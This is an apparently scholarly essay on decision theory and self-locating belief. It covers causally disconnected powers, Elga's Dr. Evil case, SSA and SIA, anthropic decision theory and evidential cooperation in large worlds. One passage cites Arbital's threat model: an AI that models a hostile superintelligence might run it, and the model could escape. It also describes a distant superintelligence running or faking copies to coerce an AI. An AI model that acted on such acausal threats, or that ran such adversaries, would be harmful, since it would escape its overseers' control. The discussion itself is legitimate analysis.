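The limits are much less reassuring to someone who expects to comply, such as an agent who is used to giving in. If her credence that she will refuse is 0.01, then a credence of 0.01 in the harm is compatible with the harm having probability 0 if she complies and 1 if she refuses. She may be 99 per cent sure that there will be no harm, but only because she is 99 per cent sure that she will comply. To guarantee that she should refuse, her credence in the harm would have to be no higher than 0.0001. If her credence that she will refuse is instead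 0.99, anything up to 0.0099 is low enough. When the harm seems almost inevitable, the limits are more reassuring to someone who expects to comply, because the relevant denominator is then the probability that she complies.

An updateless agent applies the same threshold to her prior credences. She complies if, by those credences, a policy of refusing would have raised the probability of harm by 0.03, and she may keep complying even after she learns for certain that the harm did not happen.

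### Values that do not add up

Separable value is the premise that most clearly fails for some people. Treutlein relies on it for many of his results. He says that it fits someone who wants the most total well-being, but excludes anyone who cares about average happiness across all universes, or who values more of some good less when there is already a lot of it across all universes.

Suppose an agent wants at least one civilisation to survive, and values this at 1,000. She can take a precaution that raises her own civilisation's chance of survival from 0.90 to 0.95, but uses resources she values at 10. If hers is the only civilisation, the precaution is worth 50 to her, and she should take it. If she is certain that another will survive beyond the horizon, the precaution is worth nothing. If the other has an independent probability e of surviving, the precaution is worth 50 × (1 − e), and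 she should take it only if e is below 0.8. She knows exactly where she is, neither civilisation can affect the other, and she may be a causal decision theorist. What she should do still depends on what happens in the distant region, even when she has no uncertainty about it.

Caring about an average has a similar effect. Suppose that she wants to maximize average well-being across all universes, and is deciding whether to have a child whose life would have a value of 5. The child's life would raise the average if it is now below 5 and lower it if it is above 5. If nearly everyone lives in regions she can't reach, then whether she should have the child depends on how well they are doing. Similarly, if someone values variety, her choice between saving a rare orchid and a common one can depend on whether she knows that the rare one grows all over another universe.

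So the conclusion is false as stated, because a distant power can matter to a choice even when there is no uncertainty. But in these cases the agent treats the distant region like a hazard or any other fixed feature of her surroundings. She would choose the same way if the other civilisation's survival, or its people's happiness, were an accident.

The emperor who wants the tallest tower in all of reality is a harder case, because his rival does want him to lose. But if he became certain that the rival tower was 300 metres high, he would be like an athlete trying to beat a record set by someone who has since died. He would have a reason to build to 301 metres, but his rival's conduct would no longer depend on his choice in any way he could take into account.

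A distant power might even arrange its own region in order to sway someone here. If it wanted our orchid-lover to let her rare orchid die out, it could grow millions of them, and if she were certain that it had, she would save the common one instead. It would have got its way. Even so, neither a causal nor an evidential decision theorist would have any reason to resist, because the orchids are there whatever she does. (An updateless agent might, if a policy of ignoring such arrangements would have made them less likely.)

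I think the argument should therefore have a weaker conclusion. For agents who act on their present credences and whose options are still open, a disconnected power can be a strategic worry only through uncertainty. This holds even if value isn't separable. If the agent is certain of her location and of the distant state s\*, the value of each act is U(a, s\*), and calculating it doesn't involve any dependence of s\* on her choice.

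Thinking about a distant power might also create an adversary nearby. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* warns that an AI that models a hostile superintelligence in enough detail might end up running one, which might then escape. This danger doesn't depend on uncertainty, since an AI that knew everything about the original could still run the model. But it isn't an exception to the argument, because the adversary is the model, which can affect its surroundings and would be just as dangerous if the original had never existed.

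### Is a worry smaller if it depends on uncertainty?

People who deter each other in ordinary life also rely on uncertainty, so distant powers don't matter less than ordinary ones just because they rely on it. Suppose that a driver can slow down at a cost of 10, or speed past a roadside camera and risk a fine of 1,000. Many of the cameras are dummies, and she can't tell which. She should slow down if the chance that this camera works is above 0.01, which is also the threshold for the causal decision theorist who doesn't know whether she is in the power's domain. If she slows down for a dummy, she was never in danger of a fine and it influenced her only through her uncertainty, but it delayed her as much as a working camera would have.

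The size of the worry depends on the credences and the stakes. If the harm were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, our causal decision theorist would have to comply at any credence above 0.00001. Even if a power works only through uncertainty, that uncertainty may be large. Arbital treats the AI's beliefs about distant superintelligences as a serious security problem, even though the immediate harm comes from the beliefs themselves, because the AI would act on them here.

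A disconnected power differs from a speed camera in that it can deter a causal decision theorist only while she is uncertain about where she is. If the driver learns that the camera works, she has more reason to slow down than before, because certainty about what will happen *if* she speeds makes ordinary deterrence stronger. An agent who learns that she is inside the power's domain also has more reason to comply, but she has then learned that the power was not disconnected from her after all. If she learns that she is outside it, and she is a causal decision theorist, she has no reason left to comply.

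The power might also prefer to bluff. Arbital notes that a distant superintelligence would rather have the AI expect the copies than spend resources running them. A reply beneath the article points out that bluffing would not work on an AI with a good enough model of the superintelligence. In that case, the superintelligence would have a motive to run the copies. The AI's belief about the copies would then be true, and learning more about the distant region would confirm it.

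A low rate of punishment doesn't show that an offence is safe to commit. In a country where almost everyone pays their taxes, the courts convict few people of evasion, even if evasion is risky. Similarly, an evidential decision theorist's credence that a distant harm will happen may be low because she expects to comply, so she can infer little from it about what to expect if she refuses.

In the extreme case, she can be certain that the harm will happen if she refuses and will not happen if she complies. Her credence in the harm then equals her credence that she will refuse, and the correlation is as strong as it can be. She is still uncertain what the distant power does, as the argument requires, but only because she has not decided what to do herself. The two copies of one program in separate rooms are in this position, and learning more about the other room would not make the other copy's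 choice less relevant.

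## Uncertainty about where one is, and the case of Dr. Evil

An agent that can't reach a causal decision theorist with separable values can influence her only by making her doubt where she is. *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga 2004) describes how this might happen to someone with perfect defences.

Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, from which he plans to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force (PDF), which he knows never misleads anyone, sends him a message explaining that it has built a replica of his battlestation in its laboratory and put a duplicate of him inside. The duplicate, Dup, always has experiences indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the message now too. If Dup does what amounts to disarming the station and surrendering within ten minutes, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

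The PDF doesn't threaten Dr. Evil himself, and it couldn't carry out such a threat. Its message reaches him, so the two sides are not causally disconnected in the strict sense, but the message only gives him information. Someone who worked out for herself that a power in another universe was running duplicates of her would face the same problem.

Elga thinks that once Dr. Evil has read the message, he should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil. His plans aren't worth that risk of torture, so he should surrender. Elga rejects how Dr. Evil might reason before the message arrives. Dr. Evil might think that he doesn't care about duplicates, so the PDF can make as many as it likes, and that if it makes one, he should remain certain that he is Dr. Evil and the duplicate will be deluded.

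### Why his memories don't settle it

Dr. Evil remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, but so does Dup. Elga compares them to O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking. People can normally trust their memories, but this is no evidence that it is 1:00, because he knew he would remember none at 2:00 either.

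Elga states his principle in terms of centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with a particular person and time, and it represents that person's complete situation at that time. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres are in subjectively indistinguishable states. Elga's principle, INDIFFERENCE, is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence.

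Without the restriction to a single possible world, you would absurdly have to consider yourself as likely to be a brain in a vat with exactly your current experiences as to be an ordinary person. If nothing existed except that brain, nearly everything you believe about the world would be false. Elga thinks you can reasonably give such a hypothesis very little credence even if your evidence doesn't rule it out.

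Dr. Evil's doubt is different because it doesn't require him to be wrong about the world. He already believes in the battlestation, the laboratory and both men, and wonders only which man he is, so a general bias against massive error doesn't help him. Elga borrows another example from Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man is dusting brains in vats and notices that the program feeding them their experiences is called "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that some of the brains are in his subjective state, he should start to worry that he is one of them.

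### From duplicates to coin tosses

Elga argues for INDIFFERENCE with three cases about a man called Al, who knows each procedure in advance. In DUPLICATION, researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and both men wake in indistinguishable states. TOSS&DUPLICATION adds a toss of a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, but the researchers duplicate Al and wake both men however it lands. In COMA, they toss the coin and duplicate Al, but wake only Al if it lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails.

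Elga makes three claims about what Al should think on waking in TOSS&DUPLICATION:

1. His credence in heads should be 0.1.
2. On the supposition that he is Al, it should still be 0.1, because the coin has nothing to do with who he is.
3. On the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should again be 0.1.

COMA is meant to support the last claim, since anyone who wakes in COMA knows exactly what Al supposes in that claim. Al's credence in heads was 0.1 when he went to sleep, and Elga holds that he has neither gained nor lost information about the toss when he wakes.

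Equal credence follows by simple algebra. Write HA for "heads, and I am Al", TD for "tails, and I am the duplicate", and so on. The claims imply that

P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TA)] = P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TD)] = 0.1.

So P(TA) = P(TD), and since the probability of tails is 0.9, each is 0.45. P(HA) must be a ninth of P(TA), or 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for P(HD). Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 0.05 + 0.45, or one half. His credence should be the same in DUPLICATION, because the coin had no effect on the duplication.

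### Whether the argument is circular

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that Elga's treatment of COMA assumes what he is trying to prove. Suppose that Al, on waking in TOSS&DUPLICATION, is 90 per cent confident that he is Al. His credence in HA is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and his credence in TD is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If he now learns that one of these is true, his credence in heads should rise from 0.1 to 0.5. More generally, if p is his initial credence that he is Al, he should multiply his credence in heads by

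F = p / [0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)],

which equals 1 only if p is one half. So waking in COMA leaves Al's credence in heads unchanged only if he was already indifferent about who he was.

According to Azhar and colleagues, Elga replied by email that the argument isn't circular if one accepts the claim about COMA as a premise with its own appeal. They agree with the logic but don't find the premise appealing. Elga's original paper does give some grounds for it. If Al trusted his memories on waking in COMA, he would announce with relief that the coin had landed heads. He could have predicted the night before that whoever woke would say this, although nine times in ten it would be the duplicate. The same objection applies, less strongly, if Al would wake 90 per cent sure that he is Al. The night before, he can predict that whoever wakes will think heads and tails equally likely, even though he knows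 the coin is heavily biased towards tails.

*Against Self-Location* (2024) objects instead to applying the verdict on COMA to TOSS&DUPLICATION. Only one person wakes in COMA, so asking who he is amounts to asking how the coin landed, which is an ordinary question about the world. In TOSS&DUPLICATION both men wake, and either could know everything about the world and still not know which man he was. Anticipating some resistance to this step, Elga imagines cases in which both men wake and the researchers put one back into a coma after five minutes, after thirty seconds, or immediately, and he claims that the length of the delay shouldn't matter. His argument makes the step plausible but doesn't prove it. As *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) observes, the laws of probability do not by themselves imply INDIFFERENCE, so any defence of it must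 use further assumptions that are merely plausible.

### Weatherson's objections

Weatherson had already attacked the claim about COMA for another reason in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005). He distinguishes risk from uncertainty, following Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Nobody has such a reason to assign a precise probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks the question of which man one is resembles the nuclear case more than the roulette case, and that ignorance shouldn't produce a precise guide to action.

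He compares COMA to a race with six horses. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. At first her credence that the die landed on 2 is one in six. Then she hears Mack celebrating and realises that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Her credence about the die should now be as vague as her credence about the horse. When Al wakes in COMA, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so his credence in heads may become vague too.

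Weatherson represents a vague credence by a range of probabilities. Dr. Evil can treat the two hypotheses alike by giving both the same range, such as 0.4 to 0.6 or even 0 to 1, so symmetry alone doesn't require him to give each a credence of one half.

Weatherson also thinks that INDIFFERENCE leads to paradox. In one story, Dr. Evil tells Morgan that he has made infinitely many duplicates of her and given everyone a serial number, starting with 0 for the original. Morgan must give every number the same credence, which can only be zero. These credences add up to zero, although she is certain that she has some number, so she must reject countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. Dr. Evil adds that everyone is immortal, and that he wipes each person's memory every fifty years and counts the wipes.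 Whatever Morgan's serial number is, only finitely many wipe counts are less than or equal to it, so she should be certain that her wipe count is higher. By the same reasoning, whatever her wipe count is, she should be certain that her serial number is higher.

Another story requires only that infinitely many duplicates be possible. Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise he releases him, makes two duplicates of him as he was at the start, tells them the same story, and rolls again. He then either tortures both duplicates or makes two duplicates of each, and so on. Each Odysseus who hears this story is waiting for a die roll with a one in six chance of torture. But if the process stops after one roll, the only Odysseus is tortured. If it stops after two, two out of three are tortured, and after three, four out of seven. The proportion is always above one half,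 so INDIFFERENCE seems to imply that his credence in torture should also be above one half.

Finally, Elga assumes that two people who can't tell their situations apart have the same evidence. Timothy Williamson and others hold that a person's evidence depends on what she knows. On such a view, Dr. Evil may know that he is on the moon, but Dup can't know this about himself because he isn't there. The two men would then have different evidence, even though neither can tell their situations apart.

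### What survives

Builes (2024), in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, answers these objections with a modified principle that requires an agent to be indifferent among the positions in a world that are compatible with her evidence, whatever the right account of evidence is. This avoids the dispute about evidence but weakens the threat to Dr. Evil, because the principle doesn't require him to doubt that he is on the moon if his evidence includes that fact.

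Builes suspects that countable additivity is false anyway, but says that anyone who wants to keep it can restrict the principle to worlds with finitely many candidates. This restriction resolves the Morgan case but doesn't seem to resolve the Odysseus case, because there are finitely many Odysseuses unless the die never lands on 6, which has probability zero. The paradox is a real problem for INDIFFERENCE, though perhaps not a strong reason to reject what it implies for one man and one duplicate.

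Builes argues against vague credences on the ground that any particular range is arbitrary, except perhaps the whole range from 0 to 1. But if someone's credence that she is in a particular room covers that whole range, then on the usual interpretation she is not more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that she is in that room.

Builes also has an argument for indifference that doesn't involve coins or comas. Suppose Dr. Evil is 90 per cent confident that he is the man on the moon. He has to accept that Dup, who seems to have the same evidence, is 90 per cent confident that *he* is the man on the moon. So each thinks the other is probably the one facing torture, and neither can point to anything the other has overlooked.

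Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, consider replacing indifference with a bias against being deceived. They worry that cosmologists might find good evidence that most beings with our experiences are brains that form by chance and hallucinate for a moment. Under indifference, we would then have to reject the cosmology or conclude that we too are hallucinating. In one version of the bias, a deceived person gets a tenth of the probability of an undeceived person in the same world. If Dup counts as deceived, Dr. Evil's credence that he is Dup falls to one in eleven. The bias also has drawbacks. In one of their examples, an agent who combines it with a common rule about self-location is about 65 per cent confident, before a fair coin is tossed, that it will land heads.

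So Elga has not proved INDIFFERENCE, but it remains a reasonable default, and Azhar and colleagues themselves accept both the principle and the conclusion that Dr. Evil should surrender. He can have reason to surrender even if his credence that he is Dup isn't exactly one half. Suppose surrendering is equally bad for him whoever he is. If his credence is one half, he should surrender when torture is more than twice as bad as surrendering. If it is one in eleven, torture has to be more than eleven times as bad. If it ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, torture more than five times as bad is enough throughout the range. He can comfortably refuse only if his evidence rules out his being Dup, or if his credence is so vague that it gives him no guidance.

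Elga is uneasy about this result because it could make the fate of the Earth depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same subjective state as him and each facing torture if it surrendered. On reading the message, he would conclude that he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The PDF could respond with thousands of brains facing torture if they refused, Dr. Evil with millions more of his own, and so on.

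### Duplicates in other universes and at other times

INDIFFERENCE applies to a power in another universe only if its copies belong to the same possible world as the original. A possible world could be the whole of reality, however many universes it contains, or a single connected universe, as David Lewis used the term. Builes argues for the first reading. If the people in other universes are as real as we are, leaving them out would be as arbitrary as leaving out people on other planets. An agent who believes that a distant universe contains copies of her should therefore wonder whether she is one of them. Copies beyond the cosmic horizon count on either reading, since they are in our universe.

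Duplicates may also live at different times. Sebens and Carroll, in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014), imagine that the PDF is scanning Dr. Evil's laboratory now and will unstoppably build the replica next week. They say he should start to wonder whether he is mistaken about the date. They derive indifference in another way, from the principle that an agent's credences about her location shouldn't depend on what is happening elsewhere. They admit that the proof is so quick that readers may doubt the principle. On Builes's view, whether Dr. Evil must worry about next week's replica depends on his metaphysics. If he believes that only the present exists, indifference doesn't require him to worry.

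### A power that may not exist

Dr. Evil is certain that Dup exists, but an agent thinking about a power in another universe is usually unsure whether it exists. Suppose her credence that it exists is 0.001, and that if it exists it runs 999 copies of her. INDIFFERENCE implies that, if it exists, her credence that she is a copy should be 0.999. But this doesn't fix her credence that it exists, because the principle doesn't compare different possible worlds. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) makes the same point about the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes on Monday and, if a fair coin lands tails, wakes again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. Her three possible wakings feel the same, but INDIFFERENCE requires equal credence only for the two that follow tails.

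Philosophers usually fill the gap with one of two assumptions, which *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) defines. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an agent gives each possible world the probability it would have for an outsider who ignored her existence. Within each world, she then reasons as if she were randomly chosen from her reference class, the people she considers comparable to herself. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she reasons as if she were randomly chosen from all the observers who might exist, given what she knows, so she gives more weight to worlds that contain more people who might be her.

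For now, let the reference class contain only people in the agent's own subjective state. The arithmetic is then:

| | No power | Power exists |
|---|---|---|
| Initial credence | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| People in the agent's state | 1 | 1,000 |
| Credence under SSA | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Initial credence × number of people | 0.999 | 1 |
| Credence under SIA | 0.49975 | 0.50025 |

To find her credence that she is a copy, she multiplies her credence that the power exists by 0.999, the proportion of copies among the thousand. The result is about 0.001 (0.000999) under SSA and about 0.5 (0.49975) under SIA.

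Suppose, as in the earlier example, that complying harms her by 10 wherever she is, and that refusing harms her by 1,000 if she is a copy. A selfish causal decision theorist should comply if her credence that she is a copy is above 0.01. The expected harm from refusing is about 1 under SSA, so she should refuse, and about 500 under SIA, so she should comply.

SSA is less reassuring than it looks, because its result depends on who is in the reference class. Suppose the class also contains a million other people who exist whether or not the power does. If the power exists, 1,000 out of 1,001,000 people are in the agent's state, and if it doesn't, only one out of 1,000,001 is. The agent is therefore almost 1,000 times more likely to find herself in that state if the power exists, which raises her credence that she is a copy to about 0.5. If the power's existence would also add a billion people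 who aren't copies, her credence falls back to about 0.001. Armstrong describes this sensitivity to outsiders in the Sleeping Beauty problem, as do Dogramaci and colleagues.

SIA doesn't depend on outsiders in this way, but it gives great weight to hypotheses with many copies. If an agent has credence p that a power runs N copies of her, and is certain that there are otherwise none, her credence that she is a copy is pN / (1 + pN). If there is one chance in a million that a power runs a billion copies of her, she would be 99.9 per cent confident that she is one of them. If the expected number of people in her position is infinite, SIA gives no answer. This happens to Odysseus, because each round of duplication is five-sixths as likely as the last but involves twice as many people.

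Each assumption also has awkward consequences in simpler cases. Under SSA, Sleeping Beauty wakes with a credence of one half in heads. If she then learns that it is Monday, her credence rises to two-thirds, even if nobody will toss the coin until that night. Under SIA, it starts at one-third and rises to one half, which is the chance of heads. But in a story by Nick Bostrom, a presumptuous philosopher who accepts SIA bets at enormous odds that the universe is the larger of two that physics treats as equally likely, and keeps doing so despite strong experimental evidence against it. Armstrong points out that SIA favours the larger universe only if it contains more philosophers like him, not just more people. Neither assumption has won general acceptance, so an agent may reasonably be unsure whether her credence that she is a copy should be one in a thousand or one in two.

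### Whose suffering counts

If Dr. Evil is the original, nothing bad will happen to him if he refuses to surrender. He has reason to do so only because he might be Dup, and only if he cares what happens to *himself*, whichever man he is. Armstrong compares two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. They can state their preferences in the same words but want different things. The same is true of Dr. Evil and Dup if each wants to avoid being tortured himself.

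Suppose instead that what they both want is for the man on the moon to flourish, whoever they are themselves. If the one deciding is the original, surrender would ruin his plans. If he is Dup, his own torture doesn't matter to him. He should therefore refuse, however confident he is that he is Dup. The same is true of a fanatic who cares only that the bomb goes off. (If the PDF knew that, it might not bother to make a duplicate.)

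If Dr. Evil cares about Dup, he may have a reason to surrender even when he is certain he is the original. He and Dup are like the two programs in separate rooms, and evidential and causal decision theory disagree about both pairs in the same way. But a causal decision theorist who is unsure who he is can think he may be the person whose surrender would save Dup.

### Linked decisions

Armstrong notes that an evidential decision theorist who accepts SSA will generally choose the same acts as a causal decision theorist who accepts SIA. This holds for the agent with 999 possible copies if she cares about each of them as much as herself and her reference class contains nobody else. If she is a causal decision theorist who accepts SIA, she expects a loss of 10 from complying and a harm to herself of about 500 from refusing. If she is an evidential decision theorist who accepts SSA, she keeps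 her credence in the power at 0.001 but supposes that all her copies will choose as she does. The expected harm if they all refuse is 0.001 × 999 × 1,000 = 999, and the expected loss if they all comply is 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 19.99. Refusing is about fifty times as bad as complying in both calculations.

Since people can act alike while disagreeing about the probabilities, Armstrong proposes that agents not assign probabilities to being one person or another. In his anthropic decision theory, an agent asks what she and the others in her position should all do, rather than which of them she is.

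The theory relies on what he calls a linking, a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if it becomes true when both agents believe it. Two copies who hold the same belief about whether they will decide alike will reason in the same way, and so will decide alike. The belief that they will decide alike is therefore self-confirming, while the belief that they will decide differently makes itself false. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. She then maximises expected utility assuming that the linking holds, using the probabilities an outsider would assign to each world.

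For the agent with 999 possible copies, the relevant probability is 0.001. The copies all choose alike, and what they should choose depends on what she values:

| What she values | Expected loss if all comply | Expected loss if all refuse | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare of everyone in her state | 19.99 | 999 | Comply |
| Average welfare of everyone in her state | 10 | 0.999 | Refuse |
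| Welfare of the original only | 10 | 0 | Refuse |

An agent who cares about the total behaves as if she accepted SIA, and one who cares about the average behaves as if she accepted SSA. The problem of reference classes also reappears, because the second agent's choices depend on whom she averages over. Armstrong shows that if she includes a large population of outsiders as well as her copies, her choices approach those of someone who cares about the total.

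Selfish agents are harder to handle. Armstrong considers a version of Sleeping Beauty in which a coin toss creates either one person or two, nobody is the original, and each cares only about herself. She bets as if she accepted SIA if she identifies herself with a particular body, and as if she accepted SSA if she identifies herself with a certain psychology. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept. Dr. Evil's case is harder still, because only one of the two men can face torture. If Dr. Evil knows only that he wants to avoid pain himself, he can't yet rank the outcomes from an outsider's point of view. He must first decide whose pain counts as his, which brings him back to the question of who he is.

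Before the message arrives, a selfish Dr. Evil would want to commit to refusing, since the original loses nothing by refusing. Armstrong's principle that agents can commit their future selves doesn't apply to selfish copies, because their preferences differ. Dup would remember making the commitment, but he would have a strong selfish reason to break it.

Anthropic decision theory can also handle some cases with infinitely many observers, provided that utilities are bounded or there are only finitely many options. The agents do not have to be exact copies either. In one example, Sleeping Beauty can buy a coupon on each waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She cares only about a cause that will receive the profits, so two coupons after tails are worth twice as much to her as one, and she should pay up to about 67 pence for each. Armstrong then supposes that on each waking there is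 an independent 50 per cent chance that she values the coupon at 5 pence more. Below 67 pence she will buy whether or not she has the extra valuation, and above 72 pence she will decline either way, so at those prices the belief that both wakings will lead to the same decision is self-confirming. Between those prices, holding that belief no longer guarantees that it is true.

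## Uncertainty about what a distant agent will do

Under evidential decision theory, an agent who is certain where she is can still have a strategic worry if her choice is evidence about what a distant agent will do. Two copies of one program clearly meet that condition. It is less clear whether two civilisations meet it if they merely think along similar lines and want different things.

### Superrationality

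In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter argued that players don't have to be copies of each other for their choices to match. He wrote that ideal reasoners who face the same problem "will necessarily come up with the identical answer eventually" (quoted in Fourny 2017, *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*). He compared this to arithmetic, where two people who add correctly get the same sum without consulting each other. He called this way of thinking superrationality.

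In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A superrational player ignores the outcomes in which the players choose differently, because she thinks reason will lead them both to the same choice. Mutual cooperation is the better of the two remaining outcomes, so she cooperates. If she thought her opponent was an ordinary game theorist, she would defect, because she would no longer have reason to expect them to choose alike.

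Superrational players reason identically and so adopt the same policy, but they don't always act the same way. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to any one of twenty people who sends him a telegram, but pays nobody unless exactly one of them does. If all twenty reasoned that they should send one, or that they shouldn't, nobody would win. Their best shared policy is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on one chosen number, which gives about a 38 per cent chance that exactly one telegram arrives.

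Hofstadter's method applies only to symmetric games, in which every player has the same options and payoffs. Civilisations in different universes are unlikely to be in one. Fourny extends the idea to asymmetric games by assuming that each player would correctly predict the other whatever either of them chose. His procedure eliminates every outcome that gives some player less than she could guarantee herself, then works out what each could guarantee among the outcomes that remain, and repeats. Here is one of his games, with the row player's payoff first:

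| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player can guarantee herself 5 by choosing Bottom, and the column player can guarantee herself 3 by choosing Right. Only three outcomes give both at least that much: (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). Among these, Top guarantees the row player 6 and Left guarantees the column player 8, so only (6, 8) remains. Players who each took the other's choice as fixed would reach (5, 6), which is worse for both.

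In some games the procedure eliminates every outcome and gives no answer. Its main assumption is also far too strong for agents in separate universes, since nobody here can predict a distant civilisation perfectly. A choice here might at most be partial evidence about a choice there.

### Cooperation between strangers who want different things

Caspar Oesterheld's proposal, now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), needs only partial evidence about what distant agents will do. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason about decisions much as we do but have other values. Some of them care what happens outside their own regions. If an agent here gives some weight to their values when she acts, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere give some weight to hers. All of them may end up better off by their own values without sending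 or receiving anything.

The gains arise because resources often do more for someone else's aims than for one's own. A civilisation that wants to preserve its languages might save nearly all of them with a hundredth of its wealth, and get little from spending the rest on the last few dialects. If civilisations elsewhere love music and would preserve some languages in return, it could spend that wealth on a lot of music instead. Treutlein points out that when an agent is already doing the best she can by her own values, she loses almost nothing by diverting a first small amount of resources, just as the first step from the top of a smooth hill loses hardly any height. Some agents will also be better able to serve others' aims than their own. For example, a civilisation surrounded by empty space may want dense cities, while one in a crowded region wants wilderness.

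Agents can all gain even when no two of them can benefit each other. For example, a first agent may be able to benefit only a second, the second only a third, and the third only the first.

An agent has nothing to gain from trading with agents who share her values exactly, because they already want what she wants. They still count against trading with others. If her choice is evidence about anyone's, it is evidence about theirs, so when she diverts resources to music, she should expect them to do so too, which leaves less for the values they share.

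### A bargain that nobody negotiates

Treutlein treats ECL as a bargaining problem with incomplete information. Each universe has one player, who knows her own type (her values and circumstances) but has only credences about everyone else's. If values add up across universes, the expected utility of an agent of type t is

EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t),

where n is the number of players, p(t′ | t) is her credence that any given other player is of type t′, and u(t′, t) is the utility that a player of type t′ produces for type t. When n is large, the first term hardly matters, since almost everything she cares about happens elsewhere. A compromise is then good for her if what she gains from each agent of another type, weighted by how common she thinks such agents are, exceeds what she loses from each agent of her own type, weighted in the same way. Her own sacrifice is a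 negligible part of the cost.

The agents also have to settle on a compromise without talking. Treutlein proves that, if the available trade-offs are smooth, they will leave some mutual gains unclaimed unless they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Suppose one agent could produce 2 more units of Bob's utility by giving up 1 unit of Alice's, and another agent could produce 4. If the first agent gives Alice 1 more unit, Bob loses 2. If the second then takes 0.75 units from Alice, Bob gains 3. Overall, Alice gains 0.25 units and Bob gains 1. Such improvements run out only when every agent faces the same exchange rate at the margin, and agents who maximise different sums will stop at different rates.

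The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Oesterheld had suggested scaling each utility function by its variance, so that nobody counts for more just because her numbers are bigger. Treutlein objects that this can make someone worse off than if she had stayed out. In his example, one agent can give up 1 unit to give another 3, and the other has nothing useful to offer back. Their variances are equal, so the rule requires the first agent to make the gift, though she has no reason to.

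He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without a deal. It gives everybody something and doesn't depend on the units in which anyone measures utility. It is also simple, and economists found it before its rivals, which he takes as some evidence that thinkers elsewhere would find it. He admits that this last argument is a judgement of psychological plausibility.

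For such a compromise to be stable, each agent's part in it must be her best choice given the evidence it provides about what the others will do, as in a dependency equilibrium. Generalising one of Spohn's results, Treutlein shows that a plan is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves every type at least as well off as they would be if all agents pursued their own values at home. An agent can therefore coherently believe that everyone will cooperate, and cooperate for that reason. But many plans meet this condition, including the one in which nobody cooperates, so an agent needs some further reason to expect the others to follow the same plan as her.

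Treutlein acknowledges a deeper difficulty. The model assumes that before an agent chooses, she already has beliefs about what her choice is evidence for. But a similar agent elsewhere is trying to work out the same thing about her, and what each should infer depends partly on how the other decides to respond, so neither can finish the inference before deciding. Treutlein thinks people can still have sensible beliefs about such cases without solving this problem, but one commenter on his draft said it was among the reasons to doubt that ECL has practical implications for humans.

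### How quickly the gains shrink

One of Treutlein's examples has two types of agent, equally common overall. Each agent has one unit of resources to divide between the two types' values, and the utility it produces for each is the square root of what it spends. Let q be an agent's credence that any given other agent is of the other type. If everyone spends a share s on the other type's values, then what she can expect from each other agent is

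(1 − q) × √(1 − s) + q × √s.

Without cooperation, s is zero and her expected payoff is 1 − q. Because the two types are in symmetric positions, the Nash bargaining solution is the share that maximises her expected payoff, s = q² / [q² + (1 − q)²]. Her expected payoff is then √[q² + (1 − q)²].

Suppose q is one quarter. She and everyone else should spend a tenth of their resources on the other type, and she can expect about 0.79 instead of 0.75, a gain of 5.4 per cent. In a second example, utility rises with the logarithm of resources, and each agent may have as much as a billion units to spend. The table compares the two:

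| Credence in the other type | Share given, square-root returns | Gain | Share given, logarithmic returns | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9.4% |

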